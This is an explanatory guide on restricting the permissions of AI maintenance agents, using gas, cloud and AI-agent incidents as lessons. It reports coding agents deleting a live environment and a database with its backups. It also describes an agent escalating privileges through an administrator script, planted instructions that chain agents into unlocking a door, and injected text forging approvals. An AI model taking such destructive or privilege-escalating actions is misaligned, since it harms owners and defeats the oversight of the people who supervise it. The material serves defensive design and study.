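The gas network around Lawrence, Massachusetts, supplied homes at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi), which household appliances could use directly. Fourteen stations fed it with gas from pipes at about 75 psi. Each station had two regulators in series, the second as a backup for the first. A regulator is a valve that opens when the pressure downstream falls and closes when it rises. A narrow pipe called a sensing line connects it to the main, the street pipe whose pressure it controls. These regulators could change only the flow of gas, but that was enough to cause a disaster because the gas upstream was at about 75 psi.

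*Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) is the official account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the old main. This did no harm while the mains were connected, because both were at the same pressure.

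Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September, a crew about half a mile away cut off the old main, and the pressure in it began to fall. The regulators' sensing lines were connected to that main, so the regulators responded by opening. The extra gas flowed into the plastic main and the homes connected to it. Because it could not reach the old main, the control loop was broken, and the pressure in the sensing lines kept falling until both regulators were fully open.

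Tests after the accident found that the regulators worked as designed, and the crew had followed its written instructions. The station also met the federal requirements for protection against excess pressure, which called for two devices that a single incident, such as a vehicle crash, could not disable together. But cutting off one pipe disabled both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once.

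The second thermometer suggested earlier for the cold store has the same weakness. If builders later wall off the aisle where both thermometers hang, the readings will match but won't show the temperature of the food. Whoever checks the thermometers needs to know where they are as well as whether their readings match.

Staff at the gas company's monitoring centre in Ohio could see the gas pressure but could not close a valve remotely. The centre recorded a sudden pressure rise at 3:57 p.m., and its first alarm went off at 4:04. Staff phoned a technician at 4:06, and the Lawrence fire department began answering emergency calls at 4:11. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators, reduced the flow and shut them off. At 5:19 a supervisor found a pressure of 2.5 psi at a home near the work site, about five times the normal level.

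The company had better opportunities to prevent the accident during planning. In 2016, the leader of the construction team wrote in an e-mail that the sensing lines would eventually have to move. A contract inspector later said that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss this further as the project progressed. The work then stopped for more than a year, and nearly all the project staff changed. No work order covered the move. The department that maintained the regulators did not take part in the safety reviews, which did not require its signature.

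The company's parent, NiSource, had already warned in a 2015 notice that a damaged or disconnected sensing line could open a regulator and cause a "catastrophic event". But the notice required precautions only for digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. That limit covered equipment a digger could hit, but work elsewhere on the main could also affect the sensing lines.

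The explosions and fires killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital. They damaged 131 buildings, including at least five homes that were destroyed. The company cut off gas to 10,894 customers, most of whom went without it for up to three months, and officials asked more than 50,000 residents to leave their homes.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was weak engineering management, which allowed the company to abandon the main before moving the sensing lines. It listed inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor. NiSource pointed to the long delay, but the agency found that the same work would have caused the same accident two years earlier. In 1977, a gas company in El Paso, Texas, had isolated a cast-iron main with sensing lines attached and overpressurised more than 750 customers' lines. The NTSB called the two accidents nearly identical and recommended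 protection that a single mistake or equipment failure cannot defeat.

### AWS, October 2025: two copies of one program

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing to other companies. Many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates its name into the numerical addresses of computers that can answer. AWS constantly adds and removes computers, so it uses software to keep these addresses current. AWS's account of a DynamoDB outage, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, describes conventional automation and does not mention AI.

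One program writes plans, each listing the addresses to use. Three identical copies of a second program install the plans, so the work continues if one copy fails. These copies could change the live address records and delete old plans. Late on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other.

1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the copy began to install it, but ran into unusually long delays.
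2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and the second copy quickly installed one of them.
3. The first copy finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second copy began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than the one it had just installed. One of these was the first copy's plan, which was now in use.
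5. DynamoDB's main address record was now empty, and programs trying to make a new connection could not find the database.

Software engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Each copy's action made sense given what it had last checked. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any copy from installing another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

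A maintenance agent could do the same with a charging schedule. Suppose one copy of the agent checks at 18:00 that its schedule is the latest, waits 40 minutes for a charger to respond, and then installs the schedule over a newer one. A second copy then deletes old schedules, including the one now in use. The robots would have no charging schedule for the night, although both copies could truthfully report that they had completed their tasks. Checking the schedule's age again at the moment of installation and refusing to delete any schedule in use would prevent this.

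AWS engineers traced the problem to the address records 50 minutes after the outage began. Some of the company's internal tools also relied on DynamoDB, and the engineers had to get these working before they could continue. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours into the outage. Anyone who designs an agent that controls its own power supply should check whether its repair tools depend on the systems they are meant to repair.

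The disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours. A program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the program stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

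Automatic health checks then worsened the outage. AWS began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment sometimes failed its checks. The automation repeatedly removed this equipment from service and put it back after the next successful check. As the checking system became overloaded, it also began to shift traffic away from whole data-centre zones. Engineers could turn off this automatic response because its off switch worked independently of the checks. They did so at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back into use.

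According to AWS, the main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, though a few customers of one database service had to wait until the following morning for it to recover. Calls failed at phone centres using an AWS service, and some customers could not open support requests. AWS did not estimate the financial cost in its summary.

AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. Such a limit is useful for maintenance agents too, because it does not require anyone to foresee why the checks might be wrong.

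### Kiro, December 2025: an agent or its permissions

Kiro is an AI coding tool from AWS that can take actions for its users. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system used by customers. The tool decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources in which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that it mainly affected China.

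Amazon disputed this account the following day. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

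An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, another technology publication, that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that users decide which actions it may take. In this case, the spokesperson said, an engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) with "broader permissions than expected". AWS said it had since added numerous safeguards.

The Financial Times's sources say an agent chose to delete the environment, and Amazon says the role allowed it, so both accounts can be true. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't show whether an engineer would have. Developers often rebuild a test environment from scratch when something goes wrong, and a tool that has learned this habit could apply it to a live system, where it does much more damage. Nobody has published the figures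 needed to compare how often agents and engineers make this mistake with the same permissions.

The dispute makes little practical difference to the person setting up the permissions, because a narrower role would have blocked the action whether the agent made a poor choice or the role was the whole problem. The warehouse equivalent of "delete and recreate" would be to reset the refrigeration controller to its factory settings to clear a fault. That might well clear it, but it would also erase the setpoint and the alarm threshold.

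Employees told the Financial Times about another recent incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem on its own. Someone could have stopped each action only if the agent had to wait for an answer or a person was watching at the time.

### PocketOS, April 2026: a database and its backups

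In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a database and its backups at the company PocketOS. The agent had write access to both, and a backup it could not write to would have survived.

Backups that share an account with the original protect against a failed disk, but not against a mistaken command from that account. A warehouse has the same problem if the agent's server holds the only saved copy of the alarm thresholds and battery limits. After a bad change, technicians would need that copy to look up the old settings, but the agent could have changed or deleted it during the same repair.

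### Whether AI maintenance agents have caused physical harm

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an LLM maintenance agent injuring someone or damaging equipment at an industrial site. The RISE sawmill test used simulated timber, and the Kiro and PocketOS incidents involved data and computing services. Automated sites have had physical accidents, including fires at Ocado's robot warehouses and at battery-storage plants, but none of these is known to have been caused by an LLM agent.

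The absence of known serious accidents is weak evidence that AI maintenance agents are safe, mainly because few have had direct control of equipment for long. Suppose 50 warehouses each ran one for a year without a serious accident. If the true risk were 6% per site per year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. The record would therefore rule out risks much above 6% with reasonable confidence, but most owners would consider a 6% annual risk far too high.

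If only one accident in five became public, the same clean public record would be compatible with a higher risk, nearly 30% per site per year. Both the number of sites and the share of accidents reported are invented for this calculation, since nobody seems to know the real figures.

Some incidents probably stay hidden. The Kiro interruption became widely known because employees spoke to a newspaper. Fortune (2026) describes a later dispute over internal Amazon documents, which CNBC and the Financial Times had seen. The documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but a count of AI incidents based on the final version would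 still differ from one based on the draft.

Physical industries have similar gaps. After the Merrimack Valley explosions, NiSource gave investigators a list of four earlier cases of excess pressure and one near miss in its network over 15 years, none of which the NTSB had investigated. At Taum Sauk, the owner did not report the broken gauges to FERC in time. A site that has a small accident with an AI agent may have even less reason to publicise it, particularly if the supplier's contract keeps technical details confidential.

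An accident may also become public without anyone learning that an agent was involved. If a battery catches fire after an agent raised its temperature limit through a shared account, investigators may attribute the fire to human error, or to a faulty battery if the fire destroyed the agent's log. Near misses are the most likely to go unrecorded, because a technician who notices a strange setpoint will probably change it back without reporting it.

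Anyone deciding whether a system may run should ask its supplier for figures such as how many hours the agent has spent with write access to real equipment, how often people had to reverse its changes, and how often independent protection stopped the equipment, as well as its accident record. A few hundred hours without an accident can't support a strong claim about rare accidents.

### Missing safeguards and the relevance of cases without AI

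The missing safeguards listed below come from official findings where these exist. For Kiro and PocketOS, they are inferred from what the agents reportedly did.

| Case | Did it involve AI? | Safeguard that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | No | A backup shut-off below the lowest point of the wall; a spillway |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | No | Pressure protection that did not depend on the abandoned main |
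| AWS, October 2025 | None mentioned in AWS's account | A fresh check before each change; a block on deleting the plan in use |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, but Amazon denies that AI was the cause | A role limited to the task; an enforced approval before deletion |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Backups that the agent could not delete |

The physical lessons apply almost completely to AI agents. Water would have gone over the wall at Taum Sauk whether a PLC, a person or a language model was controlling the pumps, and a spillway would have carried it away in each case. A gas valve that closes at a fixed pressure measured in the right pipe also works regardless of how the normal controls make decisions.

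Before the Taum Sauk accident, staff removed a sensor from the average, added a correction, changed the shut-off rule and raised the probes. They had a sensible reason for most of these changes. A maintenance agent with access to its own configuration could make all the software changes within minutes, without the e-mails that investigators used to reconstruct the history. The staff also knew more about the reservoir than an agent would learn from its data, because two of them had climbed onto a vehicle and looked at the water.

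Methods for finding such faults in advance work less well for LLM agents. The NTSB concluded that a formal failure analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each component failed, would have revealed the danger to the pressure regulators. This analysis is practical for a pressure regulator because the device always opens when the pressure in its sensing line falls. Nobody can list everything an LLM agent might do in response to a low reading. Engineers can still do the analysis, but they have to start from the agent's permissions and assume that it might make any change its account allows. For the warehouse agent, they would ask what happens if the cold-store setpoint goes to 15 °C, without needing to work out why the agent would choose it.

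An agent might also have prevented some of these accidents. In Merrimack Valley, the information about the sensing lines was spread across paper files, old maps, e-mails and the memories of a few technicians. A program that could search all the records might have shown that the regulators depended on the old main before the crew cut it off. It would have needed only permission to read the files and a way to warn the person who approved the work, not write access to any valves.

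## Listing and restricting what the agent may write

An engineer who starts from the agent's permissions needs a full list of them, but the installer's list for the warehouse is incomplete. It omits a script that the server runs every night to reset the robots' software. The agent can edit this script because it is in the same folder as the agent's repair notes, but nobody thought of access to a file in a notes folder as a permission.

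### Finding the routes back to the agent

The inventory takes four steps.

1. List every item the agent can change. Check what the agent's account can actually save, because the installer's description may be wrong or out of date.
2. Draw an arrow from each item to whatever it governs. To find the arrows, ask which people and programs read the item, and what they change as a result.
3. Follow the arrows onward until they lead to nothing new.
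4. Mark every route that ends at something that limits, measures, instructs or powers the agent.

For the warehouse, the result looks like this.

| Item the agent can change | What it governs | Route back to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-store setpoint | Air temperature; the alarm, which sounds 2 °C above the setpoint | The alarm brings a person to check the agent's work |
| Defrost times | Ice on the cooling coils | None |
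| Alarm thresholds | When a technician gets a call | The call is a limit on the agent |
| Permission list and standing instructions | What the agent may do and tries to do | Direct |
| Log entries and uptime formula | The monthly score; what technicians know | They measure the agent |
| Charging schedule and power budget | Charge in the robots and in the server's backup battery | Robots carry the agent's cameras, and the battery keeps its server running |
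| BMS limits | When a battery disconnects | They can stop charging that the agent has ordered |
| Nightly reset script | Every file on the server, because the script runs with administrator rights | It can rewrite the permission list |

Suppose the installer sees the danger of letting the agent edit the permission list and removes its write access. The agent can still add a line to the reset script. When the server runs the script as administrator at 2 a.m., the new line changes the permission list and gives the agent's account the extra permission. An agent might do this with no bad intent. If a charger rejects its restart command, a script that already performs restarts is an obvious place to put the fix.

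Here the script is the confused deputy, because it uses its administrator rights on the agent's behalf. Other agents can also be confused deputies. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated home. A user installed a web-search agent with hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent had no tool for unlocking doors, so it broadcast a request for help to the other agents, and the smart-lock agent unlocked the door. Text planted in a search result could start the same chain, even if the search agent was not malicious.

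Messages between agents therefore need arrows too. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. He draws arrows both ways between agents that can talk directly, because even an agent that only takes orders sends back results, which can influence the agent that gave the order. Similarly, if the reset script reads its list of robots from a file, anyone who can edit that file can partly control the script without changing it.

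Eight items can be searched by hand, and a larger site can automate the search. For n agents with up to m permissions each, Parisel's method compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs. Three agents with 50 permissions each give 15,000 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. The slow part is finding out what reads each file, and no software can find a route if one of its arrows is missing.

### Why permission changes must be out of the agent's reach

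Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every system, whether changes to permissions could ever give a user or program a dangerous right. An owner who wants to let the agent change some permissions may therefore be unable to confirm beforehand that it could never gain such a right.

Their model is a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something they might act on, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A fixed set of commands can add or remove rights and create or delete rows and columns. For example, one command might give program B the right to write to file F if program A owns F. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't contain it before. The safety problem is to decide whether a particular right can leak, given a starting table and a set of commands.

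The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. The cells store the program's memory, and each command carries out one step. The commands can be written so that the right leaks exactly when the imitated program finishes. A general leak checker could then determine whether any given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

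The problem becomes solvable under some restrictions:

- **One change per command.** If each command makes only a single change to the table, a procedure can decide whether a right will leak. Tripunitara and Li (2013), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original proof of how much computation this takes. It had wrongly assumed that, for this purpose, rights only accumulate.
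- **A few fixed rules for passing on rights.** Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer-security textbook.
- **No new rows or columns.** The number of possible tables is then finite, so a program could in principle examine them all. But ten programs, 30 files and three rights give 900 yes-or-no entries, and more than 10²⁷⁰ possible tables.
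- **No command that adds rights.** Nothing can leak, and the starting table already contains every right that anyone will ever have.

A fixed table of write permissions is the best choice for a maintenance agent. An engineer can check the table by reading it, and if the agent needs a permission that isn't listed, it can ask a person.

An engineer might well prove that a small system with a few known commands is safe, since the theorem doesn't show that every system leaks or that nobody could analyse one particular warehouse. But an agent that can write scripts and have an administrator account run them can in effect invent new commands, so the engineer would have to repeat the proof after every script. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

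### Cutting the access down

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out the principle of least privilege, under which each user and program has only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from mistakes and attacks. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another, so there are fewer interactions to check.

The principle is harder to apply to an LLM agent than to ordinary software, because the agent's job changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to comment on one numbered item in a software project. The agent only needs to open that item and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the item, the agent no longer needs to write at all. The principle is easier to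 apply to maintenance, because most repairs recur. The warehouse can draw up one set of permissions for a worn wheel and another for a blocked fan, and decide case by case only for other repairs.

The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides access into five layers: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the values the agent passes to it, the data that comes back, and what a helper agent inherits. Permission to "use the setpoint tool" covers only the first layer and doesn't determine whether the agent may choose 15 °C.

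#### Separate accounts for reading and acting

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, rather than one account for everything. At the warehouse, the reading account could read tickets, manuals and sensor data, but write only to a request form with boxes for the machine, the setting, the new value and the ticket number. The acting account would accept completed forms and have no access to the ticket's text. A planted instruction to raise a battery's temperature limit would fail because the form has no box for battery limits.

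An agent that can write only to permitted fields can still enter a wrong value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the steps without seeing any outside text, so that the text cannot add a step. In their test, a homeowner asked it to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL carried out the right steps in the right order but gave the attacker access. Separate accounts therefore work best together with limits on the values the agent may write.

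Another precaution is to limit what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that sets a limit for the whole task before any files or tool results are available. Helper agents can receive only part of what that limit allows. A maintenance agent takes its instructions from a ticket, which is itself untrusted text. The warehouse could therefore set the limit from the machine number and a fault code chosen from a menu, and ignore the ticket's free text until the limit is in place.

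#### Separation of duties

No single person or program should be able to both request and approve a sensitive change, a rule known as separation of duties. Parisel's analysis shows that using a second agent as the approver can fail when the requester writes the evidence that the approver reads, which he calls decision manipulation. For example, if a warehouse agent reports that a sensor is noisy, a second agent that relies on that report will probably agree to raise the alarm threshold. The approver, whether a person or a program, needs to see the sensor readings from a source that the requester cannot edit.

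#### Access that expires

Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives an example of temporary access in `sudo`, a long-standing Unix command that lends a user administrator rights for a single task. A maintenance agent could similarly receive write access to robot 17's motor settings for 60 minutes when a technician opens a repair job.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each action from limiting an agent's access over its whole life. An agent may have had permission for everything it did on Monday and still hold access on Friday that it hasn't needed since Monday, yet its log would contain no violation. The permission should end when the job closes or the hour is up, whichever comes first. The program that enforces it should also check the permission at every command, because a single check at start-up can leave an out-of-date "allow" in force, much as AWS's address program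 relied on a check whose result was out of date.

#### Proposals, logs and setpoints

The agent can read its configuration, and often needs to, but it should only propose changes. It writes the proposed threshold and the reason for it to a queue, and a technician applies the change from another account. The queue must not apply anything when nobody responds.

Logs should go to another machine that accepts new entries, numbers them, and blocks edits and deletions. If a sensor fault has made an entry wrong, the agent adds a correction and both entries remain. An agent can still write a false entry or fill the disk with useless ones, so the log machine needs its own copy of the programmable logic controller's (PLC's) readings to check entries against, and a limit on entries per hour.

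For setpoints, a small gateway program between the agent and the PLC can check each command. At the warehouse, it could accept only setpoints from 2 °C to 4 °C and changes of at most 0.5 °C an hour. Both limits are necessary. The hourly limit alone would let the agent move the setpoint from 3 °C to 15 °C in 24 hours, and the range alone would let it jump between 2 °C and 4 °C every few minutes and wear out the compressor. The agent can still cool the store when electricity is cheap, because air at 2 °C takes about two hours to reach 4 °C with the refrigeration off.

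The gateway can also slow down fleet-wide errors by sending a new motor setting to no more than two robots an hour.

The warehouse's permissions would then change as follows.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-store setpoint | −5 °C to 15 °C, at any speed | 2 °C to 4 °C, at most 0.5 °C an hour |
| Defrost times | Any | Any time outside loading hours, up to four a day |
| Alarm thresholds | Any value, and they move with the setpoint | Read and propose; the cold-store alarm stays at 5 °C |
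| Permission list, standing instructions | Write | Read and propose |
| Log entries | Add, edit, delete | Add only |
| Uptime formula | Write | Read |
| Charging schedule | Write | Write, within a power budget that the agent cannot change |
| BMS limits, power budget, backup battery, server share | Write | Read |
| Nightly reset script | Edit | Read and propose |
| Robot motor settings | All robots at once | Two robots an hour, during an open repair job |

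Anyone who makes these changes should follow the arrows again afterwards. The script no longer leads to the permission list, and the setpoint no longer moves the alarm. But the charging schedule still affects which robots can carry cameras, so the agent still has some influence over what it sees. It could also leave things out of its log entries. Removing those routes would mean taking away work the owner wants the agent to do, so the site has to monitor them instead.

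### Systems that enforce permissions outside the model

A model may not follow an instruction such as "never change the alarm threshold", so the instruction can't serve as a permission setting. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a language model refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers have therefore built systems in which ordinary code decides whether the agent's action goes ahead.

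In *Progent* (2025), one of the simpler designs, a developer wraps each of the agent's tools in code that checks every call against a list of rules. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions and can specify what happens instead when the code blocks a call. For the warehouse, a rule might allow `set_temperature` only for the cold store and only between 2 °C and 4 °C. The protection depends on the rules being right, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. *Progent* can also have a language model write rules for each request and update them as results come in. This saves work, but planted text in a result might lead the model to loosen a rule.

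MiniScope, another 2025 system, is designed to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions automatically. It starts from OAuth scopes, the named permissions that many online services grant to other programs, and uses the fact that some scopes include others, as "edit all calendars" includes "read all calendars". Where several choices remain, it gives each a score and calculates the combination with the lowest total. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. There may often be more than one. The warehouse agent could restart a frozen robot through the fleet manager or by switching its charger off and on. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which would do less harm if the agent misused it.

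Ji and colleagues' system uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the programs they govern cannot change. Each tool is labelled with what it acts on, how sensitive it is and whether outsiders can influence its output. The system draws a graph of how information has moved during the current request and checks it against the rules. One rule blocks a sensitive write if unchecked outside text has already entered that flow. In the smart-lock attack, the graph ran from the untrusted search agent through the lock agent to the door, so the system refused to unlock the door.

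The same rule would hinder a maintenance agent, because a supplier's manual is also outside text. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the system blocked two harmless tasks after the agent had looked something up in Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent those refusals but also let through any instructions someone had added to a page. For manuals, a site could check a fixed copy once and trust only that copy.

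The system also allows any action that no rule covers. For equipment, blocking such actions by default is safer. When the system prompts a user about a suspicious action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide dangerous tools until the agent has both a need and an authorisation for them. Their program plans a route to the goal and gives each route a score:

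score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk step has a risk of 0, a medium-risk step 1 and a high-risk step 4. The operator picks λ, which sets how strongly the program avoids risk. Suppose the cold store's controller reports a fault. Resetting the controller to factory settings takes one high-risk step. The careful repair takes three steps: reading the fault code (low risk), restarting one fan (medium) and checking the temperature (low).

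| λ | Factory reset | Careful repair | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Factory reset |
| 2 | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | Careful repair |

The program chooses the careful repair once λ exceeds two-thirds. Even if a reset were the only option, the agent would not see the reset tool until the required authorisation was recorded. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the program stops and asks for a person.

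Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this with seven language models on 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful too early, and planted three differently worded instructions in each. They compared it with a method that showed the agent only the tools for its next necessary step but ignored risk, and the planted high-risk calls fell from 25% to zero for every model. The results were uniform because of the test's design. A model cannot call a tool it does not have, and the 25% is the 20 tasks out of 80 that the researchers had built with a risky shortcut. A more informative test let the planted text forge the authorisation, and the rate returned to 25%. At the warehouse, an authorisation must therefore come from a technician's own login, and the words "approved by Anna" in a ticket must not count.

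Agents also get excess permissions through add-ons. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people share for agents to use. It found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, had more privilege than their task required. The table compares what three of these systems gained and lost.

| System | Security gained | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
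| Ji and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 39% to 0% on a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% in one test; 5% of harmless tasks with three or more tools blocked in another |
| Iyer and Suresh Babu | Planted high-risk calls fell from 25% to 0% | No tasks lost with λ = 2; with λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed an authorised tool failed |
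| *SkillScope* | Actions beyond the task fell by 89% | The researchers report that legitimate tasks still finished |

Ji and colleagues' system averaged 68.3%, but the loss was larger on tasks with two tools, where correct calls fell from 74% to 50%. Correct calls rose on tasks with one tool and with three or more. The rules may not have caused the drop, because the test also included a component that clears the agent's memory after each request and brings back only what seems relevant. The researchers also report better results in multi-agent tests, but they had switched the rules off for those tests, so the results cannot show how the rules affect performance.

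None of these tests involved industrial equipment. Most of the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the defence. The figures give good reason to think that code outside the model can block known attacks with a tolerable loss of performance, but a warehouse could not use them to estimate how many of its own repairs would fail.

Parisel's theory has no measured results at all. It examines a site's permissions before anything runs, and sets three conditions for what he calls least autonomy:

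1. The actions an agent can perform or influence must not span too much of the organisation.
2. Someone must have explicitly allowed every significant arrow between two agents.
3. No group of agents may be able to combine their permissions to get around an approval or a required separation.

He measures span with a tree of the organisation. The higher up the tree two resources' branches meet, the further apart the resources are. In his example, a resource in finance and one in engineering score 0.22, and a pair whose branches meet only at the top of the company scores 0.88. With a limit of 0.5, an agent can work across the two departments but not across the whole company.

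This helps find dangerous combinations among agents whose individual permissions look modest. It would be a misleading measure of danger to equipment, because reading a battery's temperature limit and changing it involve the same resource and so score zero. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out how severe an operation is, and physical safety in general.

### When narrow access blocks a repair

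Narrow access will sometimes stop the agent from doing something useful that nobody foresaw. For example, the electricity company might warn at 10 p.m. of a three-hour power cut from 1 a.m., when the cold store is at 2 °C, the lowest setpoint the gateway accepts. Warming by 1 °C an hour, the store would reach its 5 °C limit just as the power returned. The agent might correctly work out that cooling it to 1 °C beforehand would leave a one-degree margin, but the gateway would block the change.

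A wider range would have avoided the problem, and some sites may decide to allow 1 °C routinely. But no list will cover every case, and an owner who widens each permission to cover every conceivable repair will end up giving the agent the same access as the installer's original account. Temporary emergency access is a better answer. The on-call technician checks the electricity company's notice and, from a separate account, lets the agent use setpoints down to 1 °C until 6 a.m.

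Such a grant needs some rules of its own:

- A person issues it. The agent can request it but cannot issue, extend or renew it.
- It names one machine and one setting, with a new range and an end time.
- It never covers the permission list, the logs or any independent protection.
- The log machine records who issued it, when and why.
- When it ends, the gateway returns the setting to its normal range.

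Without the last rule, which is easy to forget, the setpoint would stay at 1 °C when the permission expires at 6 a.m., and the agent would no longer be allowed to raise it gradually through the values below 2 °C.

Emergency access depends on someone answering the phone. If nobody does, the agent must stay within its normal range, which will sometimes turn out worse than letting it act freely. The argument for accepting this is that food getting a little too warm is a limited, insurable loss, while the harm from an agent that can lift its own limits has no fixed maximum. The argument is weaker where delay is dangerous, such as when a gas leak needs ventilation within seconds, but a fixed automatic response suits that case better than an agent with wide permissions.

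False refusals add up even when each one is minor. Ji and colleagues found that the system blocked 5% of harmless tasks involving several tools. At that rate, a site with 100 harmless repairs a week would have about five unnecessary interruptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that designers should measure false refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A site can measure false refusals before the rules take effect by having people carry out the agent's proposed changes for a few weeks. During that time, the gateway records which changes it would have refused, and technicians mark which of those refusals would have been wrong.

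Rules also become outdated as equipment changes. If the warehouse buys five new robots, the permission list may still stop at number 40, and if it scraps a charger, the permission for it may remain. Someone soon complains about a missing permission, but an unnecessary one can go unnoticed for years. With expiry dates, permissions lapse unless somebody renews them. Rules that use labels, such as "any robot", need fewer updates than rules that name each machine, but a wrong label affects every rule that uses it. The drawing of arrows also needs an update whenever the site adds or removes a machine, script or connection, as the abandoned main at Merrimack Valley showed.

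A language model can keep the rules current fairly safely if it may remove permissions automatically but only a person may add them. Text planted to mislead the model could then cause a nuisance by getting it to remove a permission the agent needs, but it could not give the agent new powers.

Pressure on the staff is probably the hardest of these problems, because no software can stop an administrator from widening access. Amazon blamed an over-broad role for the Kiro interruption. A technician with a stopped conveyor at 3 a.m. will use the quickest fix, even if that means giving the agent the old engineering account. Emergency access should therefore be quicker to grant than permanent access. The on-call technician might grant two hours of access with a few taps and no second approval, while a permanent change waits for a second person to approve it in the morning.

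The manager should also count the emergency grants. If technicians issue the same one three times in a month, the normal permission is probably too narrow, and the site should plan a change to it during working hours, after again tracing what it lets the agent affect. If they issue grants every night for different reasons, the owners may not yet understand the agent's job well enough to delegate it.

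## Setting limits the agent cannot change

A permitted command can still be unsafe, depending on the state of the equipment when it arrives. The warehouse agent is allowed to start a defrost at any time outside loading hours. A defrost stops the cooling for half an hour, so the air in the cold store warms by about 0.5 °C. That is harmless at 3 °C, but at 4.7 °C a defrost takes the food past its 5 °C limit.

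The operating envelope is the range of physical conditions in which engineers know the equipment to be safe. For the cold store, these conditions include the air temperature and the pressure in the refrigeration pipes. A site can keep an agent inside the envelope with three layers of limits. The first is a fixed range, and any command outside it is rejected. The second is a checking program, which predicts what a command would do and replaces it if the result would be unsafe. The third is independent protection, a separate device that forces the equipment into a safe state if it still crosses a limit.

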